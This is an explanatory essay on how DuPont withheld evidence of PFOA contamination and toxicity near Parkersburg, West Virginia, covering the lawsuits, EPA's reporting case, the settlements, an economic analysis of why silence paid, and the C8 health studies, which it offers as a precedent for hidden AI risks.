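# DuPont's concealment of PFOA toxicity and its use as a precedent for hidden AI risks

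## PFOA, the Parkersburg plant and the lawsuits that exposed the record

Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA, also called C8) is a synthetic chemical that the American company DuPont used for about six decades to make Teflon, the non-stick plastic, at its Washington Works plant on the Ohio River near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA escaped from the plant into the drinking water of nearby towns. DuPont's tests found it there in the 1980s, and according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the company failed to report the results as the law required. Most of the evidence came out because a farmer sued DuPont in 1999 over dead cattle and his lawyer, Rob Bilott, obtained the company's files. The case has since become a common example of a company withholding evidence about its own product, and some writers now cite it as a precedent for how AI companies might handle evidence about theirs.

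### The chemical and the plant

PFOA is a chain of eight carbon atoms, seven bonded to fluorine and the eighth part of an acid group. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, so PFOA does not break down in nature. It belongs to the PFAS, a large family of similar compounds often called "forever chemicals".

The same structure makes PFOA a good detergent, because one end mixes with water and the other repels it. DuPont wanted a detergent for making Teflon, which forms as fine particles when a gas reacts in water under pressure. These particles tend to clump, but a little PFOA coats them and keeps them apart. PFOA is a processing aid, and little of it stays in the finished pan, so the plant's workers and neighbours had the most reason to worry.

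DuPont began buying PFOA from 3M, another chemical company, in 1951. 3M sold it as an ammonium salt, which the documents call APFO, FC-143 or C-8. The salt dissociates in water or blood and leaves PFOA, so EPA uses the names interchangeably. After 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making this family of chemicals, DuPont began making its own PFOA.

According to the EPA's amended complaint against DuPont, included in the settlement papers (EPA, 2005), PFOA left the site because DuPont vented it into the air, treated waste containing it in digestion ponds, put more waste in landfills, and discharged PFOA into the Ohio River. By 2003 the total had passed 1.7 million pounds. PFOA also turned up in the soil around the plant and in the groundwater, which fed the public wells.

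Small amounts of PFOA in drinking water matter because the body eliminates it slowly. In a 2005 memorandum that it later posted online, EPA (2013) put the half-life of PFOA in people at about 4.37 years. Someone who drinks contaminated water every day takes in PFOA faster than the body eliminates it, so the level in their blood rises for years. The agency estimated the average American's level at 5 parts per billion (ppb). By 2004, Bilott's side had tested the blood of twelve people living near Washington Works and found levels between 15.7 and 128 ppb.

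### A farmer's cattle and a town's water

Wilbur Tennant raised cattle outside Parkersburg. In the 1980s his family sold some land to DuPont, which built a landfill on it. His herd drank from a creek that ran from the landfill through their pasture. The animals wasted away, grew tumours and bore deformed calves, and Tennant counted more than 150 dead. Nathaniel Rich tells the story in "The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare", a 2016 *New York Times Magazine* article that relies heavily on the recollections of Tennant's lawyer, Rob Bilott.

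Bilott was an unlikely lawyer for Tennant to call because he defended chemical companies and advised them on hazardous waste rules at Taft Stettinius & Hollister, a Cincinnati firm. But his grandmother had lived near Parkersburg, and a neighbour of the Tennants knew her. Tennant telephoned in 1998, which is probably why some accounts give that year for the case, but Bilott filed suit in federal court in the summer of 1999. His background was useful because he knew what records a chemical company keeps and which permits and filings should exist.

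DuPont and EPA had already commissioned a report on the herd from six veterinarians, who blamed poor feeding and care. During discovery, when each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant internal documents, Bilott came across a mention of PFOA, a substance he had never heard of, and asked for everything DuPont had on it. DuPont resisted, and he got a court order. According to the complaint, the material DuPont then handed over included a record of PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, produced on 24 September 2000, and its data on public drinking water, produced on or about 18 October.

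The Tennants settled for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided what killed their cattle. The deaths are weak evidence about PFOA, but they matter because they led to the lawsuit that exposed DuPont's files.

On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent copies of the documents to EPA. EPA's complaint traces them to a case in federal court, which must be the Tennants'. The agency's memorandum describes them as papers from a class action, but that class action did not begin until August 2001. The evidence therefore reached the regulator through one family's damages claim, with no public body behind it.

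The class action, *Leach v. DuPont*, concerned drinking water in six districts on both sides of the Ohio River. In a letter to EPA headed *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting For PFOA*, the class's lawyers said they represented "tens of thousands" of people. Most were not ill, or could not show that PFOA had made them ill, and under the traditional rule a person with no injury has no claim.

West Virginia's highest court changed the law in 1999, when it ruled in *Bower v. Westinghouse* that plaintiffs could recover the cost of medical tests before they became sick. They had to show that the defendant had wrongfully exposed them to a proven hazardous substance at a level well above the general population's, that the exposure raised their risk of a serious disease, and that doctors would reasonably advise testing for it. The ruling suited cases of contaminated water, because residents could sue together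 over their shared exposure without first proving in thousands of separate cases that it had caused a tumour or a thyroid disorder. Bilott therefore filed in state court in Wood County, West Virginia, although most of the affected water districts were in Ohio.

DuPont settled in September 2004 for at least $108 million, according to ENN's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*. The money covered a cash payment to the class, water treatment, legal fees and an independent study of the residents' health. DuPont also promised up to $235 million more for medical monitoring if the study linked PFOA to disease.

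### A reporting law that relied on the company

EPA needed a cattle farmer's lawyer to tell it what was in the water largely because of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). Congress let chemicals already in use that year, including PFOA, stay on the market without new safety tests, in effect presuming them safe until someone showed otherwise. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, a 2026 law review article on the DuPont case, describe such chemicals as "grandfathered in" and add that DuPont helped shape the statute.

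For these older chemicals, EPA depended on section 8(e). Under that section, any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA "immediately" when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The only exception is when the company actually knows that EPA already has adequate information.

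Under Section 8(e), the company itself judges whether its findings meet the standard for reporting, and if it decides they do not, nobody outside knows that it made that decision. The section also does not require any testing, so a company that never looks for harm has nothing to report. Shapira and Zingales argue that when a chemical is very profitable, this arrangement rewards a company for suppressing what it knows and for not paying to find out more.

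A letter in EPA's complaint shows the judgement being made. In January 2000 a senior DuPont lawyer wrote to a lawyer at General Electric's plastics business that DuPont had considered whether PFOA in the environment was reportable and had concluded that it was not. She gave four reasons:

- 3M had already sent EPA toxicology studies.
- DuPont had reported its discharge to the river.
- DuPont had reported PFOA in the aquifer under one of its waste sites.
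- DuPont had told EPA's waste programme in February 1990 that the public wells at Lubeck, a community near the plant, contained detectable levels.

These were real disclosures, and they count in DuPont's favour, because EPA had known since 1990 that there was PFOA in the Lubeck wells. But EPA called the list misleading. The 1990 notice first said that releases "have occurred in the past" and then explained that DuPont was buying the wells, so a reader would have thought the problem was old, small and nearly over. DuPont bought the wells, and the water district opened new ones 2.7 miles from the plant. In June 1991, the same month it set its own drinking water guideline at 1 ppb, DuPont measured 2.4 ppb of PFOA in one of the new wells.

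### What EPA said DuPont withheld

EPA took more than three years to act on Bilott's documents, despite a petition from the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation. On 8 July 2004 EPA (2004) announced a complaint alleging two violations of TSCA and one of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal law on hazardous waste, between June 1981 and March 2001. It added a fourth count in December. DuPont then handed over forty-one boxes of papers during settlement talks. EPA already had most of them, but it found three more studies that it thought DuPont should have reported, and it added another count over residents' blood tests.

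| Count | Information EPA said DuPont failed to report | Penalty EPA calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blood data from 1981 showing PFOA passing from a pregnant worker to her fetus | $183.8 million (theoretical maximum) |
| 2 | PFOA in household tap water above DuPont's own guideline | $1.04 million |
| 3 | The 1981 blood data again, after EPA asked in 1997 for "known toxicological information" under the plant's waste permit | $312,300 |
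| 4 | Raised PFOA in the blood of twelve residents, from 2004 | $42,250 |
| 5 | Raised PFOA in the blood of ten people near the plant, from 2002 | No separate figure |
| 6–8 | Three rat inhalation studies from 1997 on other fluorinated chemicals | About $4.5 million together |

Count 1, which dominated the case, concerned blood tests DuPont ran on eight pregnant employees in 1981. One woman had 78 ppb of PFOA in her blood and her baby's umbilical cord blood had 55 ppb, so the chemical had crossed the placenta. The child was normal. In March 1982 DuPont told EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but it did not send the human result. It later argued that the human data merely confirmed what the agency already knew from animal data. EPA answered that it had no other human data on the point.

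The evidence against DuPont is clearer on Count 2. Its samples from taps at Lubeck homes and businesses contained 1.9 ppb in 1987, 2.2 in May 1988 and up to 3.9 in August 1991. The last figure was nearly four times DuPont's guideline, which the company described as a level expected to have no effect on people exposed around the clock. Legally, though, Count 2 was shaky. During the 1990s EPA had run a kind of amnesty in which companies audited their old files and settled past failures to report. DuPont had taken part, and it claimed that the resulting agreement waived enforcement over environmental contamination. The administrative judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the paperwork and declined to rule on Counts 2 and 3 without a hearing, which never took place.

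### The settlement of December 2005

In 2004 EPA's enforcement chief, Tom Skinner, put the largest possible fine at some $300 million but said the agency was unlikely to pursue that much, the Sun Journal reported. DuPont settled for $16.5 million, including a civil penalty of $10.25 million. The other $6.25 million went to supplemental environmental projects, which a company undertakes in exchange for a lower penalty. Of that, $5 million was for testing whether nine of DuPont's commercial products break down into PFOA, and $1.25 million was for teaching chemistry in local schools with safer and smaller quantities of chemicals. The testing proved harder than planned, and in December 2013 a consent order required DuPont to spend the last $1.5 million of the testing money on laboratory instruments for two universities, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company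 PFOA Settlements*.

EPA (2005) announced the penalty as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any federal environmental statute, but it was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum on Count 1 alone. According to the agency's memorandum, that maximum assumes a full fine for every day from 15 June 1981 to 6 March 2001 (5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500). EPA would have had to win two arguments to collect it.

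EPA needed to win two arguments to get the maximum penalty. The first was that DuPont's silence had "directly disrupted" the agency's work on risk. If the judge disagreed, EPA's penalty policy would have divided the daily sum by thirty, leaving $6.1 million. No judge had ever awarded EPA the full daily rate under section 8(e). The second was that each day of silence was a new violation. EPA expected to win on this, but DuPont could still have argued that, under the five-year statute of limitations, only the last five years before the complaint counted, which would have cut the maximum to $16.6 million. By the same arithmetic, losing both arguments would have left about $550,000.

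Seen this way, the settlement looks less like a surrender. The first four counts settled for $10 million in penalties, more than EPA could have collected on them after losing the first argument but much less than it could have collected after winning. The sums also show how small the statute's penalties were, since twenty years of silence about human data might have cost a very large company half a million dollars. EPA reported a marked rise in section 8(e) submissions from industry after it filed the complaint, so the case had some effect on other firms. The rise also suggests that other firms had been withholding information.

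In EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order*, DuPont denied the four counts in the complaints. On the four later counts, it neither admitted nor denied the facts but denied breaking the law. FloorDaily's *EPA Says DuPont Violated Reporting Rules* reported that DuPont's general counsel said in 2004 that the company had given EPA "substantial information" to support its view that it had followed the law. No judge ruled on EPA's allegations, so the Environmental Working Group overstated the outcome when it wrote that EPA "found" DuPont had behaved unlawfully. The allegations are still strong on the facts because they rest on DuPont's own dated measurements and memoranda. The open questions were mostly legal ones about what section 8(e) required and what the audit deal had waived.

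### *Dark Waters*

Most people who know the story know it from *Dark Waters*, the 2019 film based on Rich's article. Directed by Todd Haynes, it follows Bilott, played by Mark Ruffalo, through twenty years of litigation against a company that denies responsibility and covers up what it did (EPIC, *Law on Film*, 2025). DuPont objected that the film misrepresented the company's history and invented some events.

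DuPont had an interest in saying so, but a film is a poor source for what a company knew. Screenwriters compress years into scenes and write dialogue for meetings that nobody recorded. This film was also based on an article that tells the story largely through the plaintiffs' lawyer, so it doesn't independently corroborate his account. The documents show what DuPont had measured by 1984 and by 1991. The film is more useful for explaining why the case became famous enough to serve as an analogy.

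### The position in 2026

EPA tightened its limits on PFOA in the water around Washington Works only in stages. A 2002 order required DuPont to supply clean water where PFOA exceeded 150 ppb. A team working under a state order had set that threshold, which was 150 times DuPont's 1991 internal guideline. EPA lowered the threshold to 0.50 ppb in 2006, 0.40 ppb in 2009 and 0.07 ppb in 2017. By then the plant belonged to Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015.

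On 24 June 2026 the federal government and West Virginia announced a settlement with Chemours over PFAS releases and other violations at four plants, including Washington Works. Its estimated cost exceeds $450 million. The Justice Department's *Chemours Agrees to $450M Landmark Settlement Agreement for Releases of PFAS* breaks this down into $280 million for clean drinking water in West Virginia and New Jersey, $90 million for a programme to reduce discharges, $60 million for pollution controls at Washington Works and a civil penalty of $22.5 million. After reviewing Chemours's accounts, EPA based the penalty on what the company could afford. In the decree, Chemours denies any violation. The settlement does not resolve DuPont's liability for the decades when it ran the plants.

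The decree needs a judge's approval. In its *Notice of Lodging of Consent Decree* (2026), the government asked the court not to sign until the public had commented and the government had filed a further motion. North Carolina objected in July and urged the court to wait until the government had dealt with the state's concerns. No report of approval had appeared by early December 2026.

Private enforcement has had mixed results. In August 2025 a federal judge ordered Chemours to stop exceeding its permit at Washington Works, in a suit by the West Virginia Rivers Coalition. An appeals court reversed the order on 3 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemours Wins Appeal to Undo Forced Water Permit Compliance* (2026). The suit concerned GenX, which replaced PFOA as the processing aid.

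States have taken legal action against DuPont as well as Chemours. In August 2025 the two companies and Corteva, another DuPont offshoot, agreed to pay New Jersey up to $875 million in a deal that the state valued at over $2 billion including cleanup guarantees (Bloomberg Law, *DuPont, Chemours, Corteva Reach Settlement in NJ PFAS Suit*, 2025). North Carolina followed in September 2026 with a settlement that its attorney general valued at $590 million, including $135 million connected with DuPont (Inside Climate News, *Chemours to Pay $455 Million for Fayetteville Works Contamination*). New York's attorney general has sued 3M, DuPont and other manufacturers, alleging that for decades they failed to warn the public about PFAS in consumer goods such as cosmetics and food packaging (Law360, *NY AG Says 3M, DuPont Hid PFAS Risks For Years*).

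## What DuPont's internal documents show, and why silence could pay

The lawsuits made thousands of DuPont's internal papers public. They show what the company knew about PFOA when almost nobody else knew anything about it. DuPont kept releasing the chemical after finding it in its neighbours' tap water, even though cutting the releases would have cost little. Shapira and Zingales think it did so because polluting and keeping quiet was probably the profitable choice.

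### Thirty-nine documents

Public-health researchers examined 39 of the papers, dated 1961 to 2006, in a study published in 2023. Bilott had obtained them in discovery, and copies later went to an archive of industry documents at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers read every document and coded it against six strategies that earlier work had found in tobacco and other industries:

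- influencing which questions scientists study
- funding and publishing favourable research
- suppressing unfavourable research
- distorting public discussion
- changing or setting scientific standards
- taking favourable findings straight to decision-makers and the public

They found examples of four strategies, but none of publishing favourable research or taking findings straight to decision-makers. To see what outsiders could have known, they also searched the medical database PubMed for papers on PFAS toxicity from 1940 to 2002, and found 595, only 66 of them from before 1980. They estimated that the companies had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before such findings became public. They concluded that DuPont and 3M had mostly kept quiet about harm and had done less to manufacture doubt about it.

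The sample is small and a plaintiffs' lawyer collected it, so it can't show how often DuPont did any of this. The researchers also counted a harmful result as suppressed if the company never published it, which is a loose standard for a private laboratory. Shapira and Zingales worked from far more documents and interviewed people involved, but they took many details from Bilott's memoir, *Exposure*, so their study isn't independent of the plaintiffs' side either.

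### What DuPont knew by 1984

DuPont's toxicologists saw warning signs within ten years of the first purchase of PFOA. In 1961 Dorothy Hood, the company's chief of toxicology, reported that the dispersing agents used for Teflon enlarged rats' livers at low doses and advised staff to handle the agents "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's Haskell Laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 Haskell reported damaged corneas in rats, and two dogs died two days after a single dose of 450 milligrams.

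Each dog received, in a single dose, more than 200,000 times as much PFOA as a person would swallow in a day by drinking two litres of water at 1 ppb (about 2 micrograms). The animal tests showed DuPont that PFOA could do harm, but not what years of small doses would do to people.

In 1978 a DuPont doctor found borderline high liver function test results in 60% of 31 employees exposed to PFOA, though he did not think the results were clinically significant and said the group was too small for firm conclusions. A later comparison found that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common in exposed workers as in unexposed ones. DuPont sent the tests to two laboratories, chose the one with the more permissive range of "normal", and reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

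In 1981 3M told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont's scientists reviewed 3M's study and thought it was valid. The company then checked seven babies born to women who worked with PFOA, and two had defects of the eyes or nostrils. Shapira and Zingales point out that DuPont's own monitoring guidelines treated a rate of 20% as alarming, and two in seven is 29%. DuPont moved women out of PFOA work. That April it prepared an answer for employees saying the company knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by PFOA at DuPont.

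Seven births are too few to establish a rate, but the two with defects were worrying because the defects resembled those seen in rats. Soon afterward, McKusick (1982) reported in a Haskell Laboratory memo, *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)*, that a 3M pathologist had described two new birth-defect studies, one in rats and one in rabbits, and that both were negative. Shapira and Zingales do not mention this meeting. The new studies gave DuPont a reason to doubt that PFOA had caused the defects, but no reason to keep the umbilical cord blood results from EPA, because those concerned whether PFOA reached the fetus.

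Early in 1984, DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes, public fountains and a petrol station near the plant. Several samples contained PFOA.

By May 1984, DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, stayed in human blood, crossed the placenta and had reached the public's water. It suspected, on thin evidence, that PFOA affected workers' livers and their unborn children. It had already withheld the cord blood results, and it now withheld the tap water results too. DuPont did not learn until 1988 that PFOA caused cancer in animals and might do so in people.

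### The meeting of May 1984

On 22 May 1984, at least eleven DuPont officials met at headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware. Shapira and Zingales reconstruct three options from the company's documents: stop using PFOA, keep using it and invest in cutting emissions, or keep using it without that investment. Managers thought giving up PFOA would put $100–200 million of profit a year at risk. DuPont's engineers thought they could cut emissions by incineration within about two years, for $1 million to build the system and $1 million a year to operate it, or about 15 cents per pound of product. DuPont did not build the system and went on to more than double production.

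The official summary, *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), is the best evidence in DuPont's favour. It records a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", based on everything DuPont and 3M knew. But the officials also agreed, as quoted by the Environmental Working Group (EWG), that their decision would depend on "corporate image, and corporate liability". They meant only additional liability from then on, since the company was "already liable for the past 32 years". Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to favour total elimination and the product group to reply that the business could not afford it.

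The officials' worry about lawsuits doesn't prove that they thought PFOA was harmful, since harmless products also attract lawsuits. But Shapira and Zingales found that the summary omits key facts about PFOA, which made the consensus easier to reach. The summary discusses acceptable exposure for employees and states that current levels were safe. It doesn't address exposure for the people drinking the water, although their water was the reason for the meeting.

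Shapira and Zingales probably make the meeting sound more final than it was. Schmid wrote that the department still needed to develop a position on eliminating exposure outside the plant, and described the lawyers' and doctors' views as a forecast. DuPont's actions over the next few years show its choice more clearly, and they included some efforts to control exposure. Zipfel (1987), in *C-8 Reduction & Control Programs*, presented managers with a plan for reducing exposure. Smith, in *Summary of C-8 Review Meetings*, a document apparently from 1990, listed "minimizing any impact on the community" as a continuing aim. These papers suggest that at least some people at DuPont cared. But the highest PFOA readings in Lubeck's tap water doubled between 1987 and 1991, so the programmes did not protect the water.

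Shapira and Zingales say that DuPont's documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone. They find that PFOA's effects were truly uncertain, and that DuPont habitually did not try to reduce the uncertainty. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study how exposure affected workers, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". This is more damaging than anything in the 1984 summary, because by then the company had evidence of cancer in animals and chose not to investigate further. An in-house lawyer also ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about PFOA. In 1994 executives received numbered copies of a memo on its effects and had to return them for shredding. The numbering is weaker evidence, because companies also restrict sensitive papers for ordinary commercial reasons.

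### Who raised the limit from 1 ppb to 150 ppb

A state-led team set the 150 ppb guideline for PFOA in drinking water, under an arrangement that DuPont had helped to make. Shapira and Zingales mistakenly write that DuPont replaced its 1 ppb guideline with this one on its own when its tests found too much PFOA.

According to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (C8) Assessment of Toxicity Team (CATT) Report* (2002), a November 2001 agreement between DuPont and two state agencies created the toxicity team. A state official and an outside group, Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment, developed the numbers, and DuPont agreed in advance to abide by them, according to the department's slides. Shapira and Zingales cite the 1999 report on the Tennants' cattle for this episode, so they seem to have merged two different teams.

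The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection said it departed from DuPont's guidelines of 1 or 3 ppb because they rested on one two-week inhalation study from 1986, and researchers had learned much more since. But EWG calculated that the safety factors the state had described at public meetings would have produced a limit between 1.5 and 15 ppb. The team's head destroyed her notes. A judge ordered her deleted files recovered, and they showed that she had originally favoured 1 ppb, according to Shapira and Zingales, who rely here on Bilott's memoir. DuPont's leading PFOA toxicologist had also destroyed his evidence, and the judge ruled that jurors would be told to draw inferences against the company.

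Shapira and Zingales take DuPont's low guideline of 1 ppb as a sign of how dangerous the company thought PFOA was. Because the figure came from a two-week study, it could equally reflect a wide safety margin around poor data. The stronger point is that DuPont set the standard itself, found the water above it and told nobody outside the company. In the 2017 version of their article, Shapira and Zingales note that even the plaintiffs' expert did not fault the 1 ppb figure at trial, and that the criticism was of DuPont's silence afterwards.

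### What silence was worth

Shapira and Zingales then ask whether a manager who cared only about shareholders, and who somehow foresaw every later penalty, would have paid for the incinerator. They use the standard economic model of deterrence, in which a company pollutes if

B > π(L + R)

Here B is the gain from polluting, which for DuPont is the money it saved by not incinerating. π is the probability of getting caught, L is the legal penalty, and R is the business lost through a damaged reputation. They set R to zero for simplicity.

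To get B, they add the $1 million cost of building the incinerator to the cost of running it, which is $1 million a year discounted at 5.6%. That rate is the 1984 Treasury bill rate of 9.8% minus expected inflation of 4.2%. The total present value in 1984 is $18.8 million.

L is much larger before discounting. The listed penalties total about $1.14 billion, but DuPont paid nearly all of it more than twenty years after the decision. At an annual return of 9.8%, 14 cents set aside in 1984 would cover a dollar due in 2005, and less than 5 cents would cover a dollar due in 2017.

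| Year | Penalty | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Class action, health study and monitoring, EPA settlement | $473.5 million | $66 million |
| 2017 | About 3,500 injury claims | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Dividing $18.8 million by $100 million gives a break-even probability of 19%. If DuPont's managers put the chance of getting caught below that, incineration was a bad investment for shareholders.

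Delay accounts for most of this. If DuPont had paid the same penalties within two years of the decision, they would have been worth about $950 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been 2%. Almost any realistic chance of getting caught would then have justified the incinerator. But Shapira and Zingales value the profits from PFOA at about $1.1 billion in 1984 terms, so DuPont would have made more by continuing to use PFOA than by giving it up, even if it had been certain of getting caught and paying $100 million.

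### How well the numbers hold up

The 19% break-even probability is a rough estimate. The $18.8 million cost seems to be based on running the incinerator forever, but DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. Running it for 29 years would cost about $15 million, which lowers the break-even probability to 15%.

The penalty estimate may also be too high. Shapira and Zingales add $350 million for the health study and monitoring to $107 million for the class action. But the whole 2004 settlement was worth about $343 million, including the study and monitoring, so they may have counted part of it twice. Removing the overlap cuts the penalties to about $81 million in 1984 value. Combined with the cheaper incinerator, that puts the break-even probability back at 19%.

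The interest rate matters more. Shapira and Zingales cite a 13.5% rate on ten-year government debt in their appendix, which suits payments decades away better than the rate on three-month bills. Using this rate with their original list of penalties and 29 years of incineration gives a break-even probability of about 25%.

A bigger assumption is that incineration would have spared DuPont every penalty. The company was already liable for 32 years of releases, and its engineers seem to have planned to burn exhaust air from the dryers and deal with waste water separately. If incineration had avoided only half the penalties, the break-even probability would double to 38%. Incineration could even have brought trouble sooner because, as Shapira and Zingales observed in 2017, a large clean-up might have alerted the public to the earlier pollution. Both points make silence look more profitable than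 the headline figure does.

In the last trial before the 2017 settlement, DuPont said it had rejected incineration because burning PFOA might release another toxic chemical. According to Shapira and Zingales, the company's documents gave cost as a reason at the time and included detailed plans for preventing such a release. DuPont's own executives testified that incineration would have been the best way to limit the harm.

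Whether the managers really thought their chance of getting caught was under 19% is harder to establish. Shapira and Zingales argue that it took four unlikely events to hold DuPont to account:

- Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies, took the Tennants' case.
- DuPont's staff did not realise that their personal emails would sit on company servers, where the plaintiffs could obtain them.
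- West Virginia had just begun to allow claims for medical testing.
- The class's lawyers used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take part in a health study.

If each had a 50% chance, they say, all four together had a chance of 6.25%.

That multiplication gives the odds of only one of the possible routes to exposure. 3M announced its withdrawal from PFOA in 2000, after an employee had taken concerns about its chemicals to the regulator, and a different lawyer, a water utility or a former DuPont employee might have started a case. The events were also not fully independent, because a determined lawyer made the later ones more likely. Several of them affected how much DuPont paid, while the model treats getting caught as all or nothing. The response to EPA's amnesty for unreported risks, which began in 1991, is better evidence that the odds were low. Companies sent in 11,000 reports,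 four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. A manager in 1984 could reasonably have believed that firms rarely suffered for keeping quiet.

None of this shows that anyone at DuPont calculated whether silence would be profitable. Shapira and Zingales say they can't tell what odds the managers had in mind. A 1992 letter warned that PFOA might become the company's "biggest tort issue", but it is poor evidence of what managers expected in 1984, eight years earlier.

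The estimate of harm to the public needs a larger correction. Shapira and Zingales put the health costs at $369 million in 1984 value, twenty times the cost of incineration. In the 2017 version, which itemises a slightly lower total, kidney cancer makes up nearly four-fifths of the yearly cost. To get 21 extra cases a year among 70,000 people, they assume a normal rate of 3 per 10,000 and double it for everyone. They took the doubling from the screening programme designed by the Medical Panel (2013), a group of doctors set up under the class settlement.

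The normal rate is too high for the period. U.S. Medicine, a trade publication, reports about 81,600 new kidney cancer cases a year in the United States, which is roughly 17 per 70,000 people. It reports that rates have risen by 2% a year since the 1990s, so the figure around 1990 would have been nearer nine. Doubling the rate for all residents also overstates the effect, because in 2017 Shapira and Zingales attributed the doubling only to people with the highest exposure. If those people were a quarter of the residents, PFOA would have caused two or three extra cases a year.

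Their main conclusion about society still holds. Without kidney cancer, the other diseases in the 2017 table cost about $75 million, four times the price of incineration. The 19% does not depend on the health estimate, because it compares only what DuPont would have spent with what it later paid.

### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation did not deter DuPont

Companies normally have three reasons not to poison their neighbours: victims may sue, regulators may step in, and customers and employers may hold it against the firm and its managers. Shapira and Zingales argue that all three deterrents failed because DuPont and 3M had an information monopoly, meaning that nobody else had the evidence.

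People who have never heard of a chemical can't sue over it. When somebody does sue, the company can offer a larger settlement in return for secrecy, which leaves the next victim to build a case from scratch. Lawyers who are paid only if they win tend to avoid long cases about uncertain harm. Bilott was able to continue his litigation for almost twenty years because he drew a salary from a large firm.

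The regulators relied on DuPont's own reports, which were harder to connect because the company used several names for PFOA. People also moved between the two sides. The state official who signed the 2001 agreement joined a consulting firm that DuPont paid to carry it out, and lawyers who had handled PFOA for DuPont went to work for the state regulator. DuPont hired two former senior EPA officials, Michael McCabe and Linda Fisher, to deal with their old agency. Shapira and Zingales's evidence shows an opportunity for influence, but they can't say how much difference it made, and they don't claim that anyone took a bribe.

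Damage to reputations came too slowly to deter the people who made the decision. Shapira and Zingales searched news archives for the executives named in the internal documents and found that only the medical director, Bruce Karrh, appeared in coverage of PFOA. They also found that of the 29 people on DuPont's board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by 2003, when the national press took a serious interest. They found no sign that the board had taken part in the PFOA decision, but the dates show how little any senior person stood to lose.

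DuPont's local reputation helped it. It was the largest employer around Parkersburg and a major advertiser, and victims said local journalists would not cover the story. People walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in. Scientists had little data to study until the lawsuits released it, and some then met resistance. A journal accepted and later withdrew a 2004 paper on PFOA's effects by James Dahlgren, whom the plaintiffs had hired. Dahlgren suspected pressure from DuPont, but the new editor denied it, and Shapira and Zingales could not confirm it.

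DuPont behaved differently when the public knew about the danger. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, aerosol gases that were damaging the ozone layer, and its chief executive won international praise. Shapira and Zingales suspect that public awareness explains the difference. The ozone hole was widely known by then, while hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of PFOA.

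## What the health studies found and how courts used them

By 2004 Bilott had DuPont's files, but nobody knew how many of the company's neighbours PFOA had made ill. The residents' class action settlement paid for an attempt to find out. Both sides accepted three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, as the C8 Science Panel. If the panel found a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could not dispute in class members' lawsuits that PFOA could cause that disease. In return, class members gave up claims over any disease the panel did not link to PFOA, according to the West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*.

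The panel needed data on a great many people, and it got them from a paid health survey. The settlement gave the class $70 million, $20 million of it for health and education projects, without specifying how to distribute the money. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks et al., 2009) explains that the two sides then agreed to pay residents to take part in the survey. An independent company, Brookmar, gave each participant $150 for a questionnaire and $250 for a blood sample.

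### The C8 Health Project

The survey enrolled 69,030 people in 2005 and 2006, often rounded to 70,000 in later accounts. Participants had to show that for at least a year between 1950 and 2004 they had lived, worked or gone to school where the water contained at least 0.05 ppb of PFOA. Frisbee and colleagues estimate that 80% of the current residents of the six water districts took part. The estimate is rough, since it exceeds 100% in a few age groups, but turnout was clearly very high. Ill or worried people are usually the most eager to join a health study, which can skew its results, but here the $400 payment brought in most other residents too. Nobody knows how many eligible former residents stayed away.

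The median participant had 28.2 ppb of PFOA in their blood, compared with 4 or 5 ppb for Americans in general. Levels varied widely between districts, averaging about 228 ppb in Little Hocking, Ohio, and 16 ppb in Mason County, West Virginia, after adjustment for age and sex. Researchers could therefore compare people who lived similar lives in the same valley but had drunk very different amounts of PFOA.

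The project caught one serious problem with the blood tests. A second laboratory rechecked some samples and found that the main laboratory's readings from the first four months were about 30% too high. The main laboratory then retested about 25,000 frozen blood samples, and the published figures use the new results.

### How researchers estimated past exposure

A blood sample from 2005 mostly reflects PFOA exposure over the previous few years, but a cancer may take decades to develop. The panel therefore needed to know how much PFOA each person had carried in, say, 1975. No one had measured this, so *Retrospective Exposure Estimation and Predicted versus Observed Serum Perfluorooctanoic Acid Concentrations* (Shin, Vieira and colleagues, 2011) estimated it.

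They started from the plant's emissions in each year from 1951. Models of wind, rainfall, soil, river flow and groundwater turned these into a yearly PFOA concentration for the air and for each public well. The researchers then matched people's addresses to maps of the water pipes and calculated each person's yearly intake as

I = C × R

where C is the concentration in the water and R is the amount the person drank in a year. Someone who drank 1.37 litres a day, the average that residents reported, of water containing 1 ppb would take in about 500 micrograms a year. A final model estimated how much of this stayed in the blood, allowing for the body's slow elimination of PFOA.

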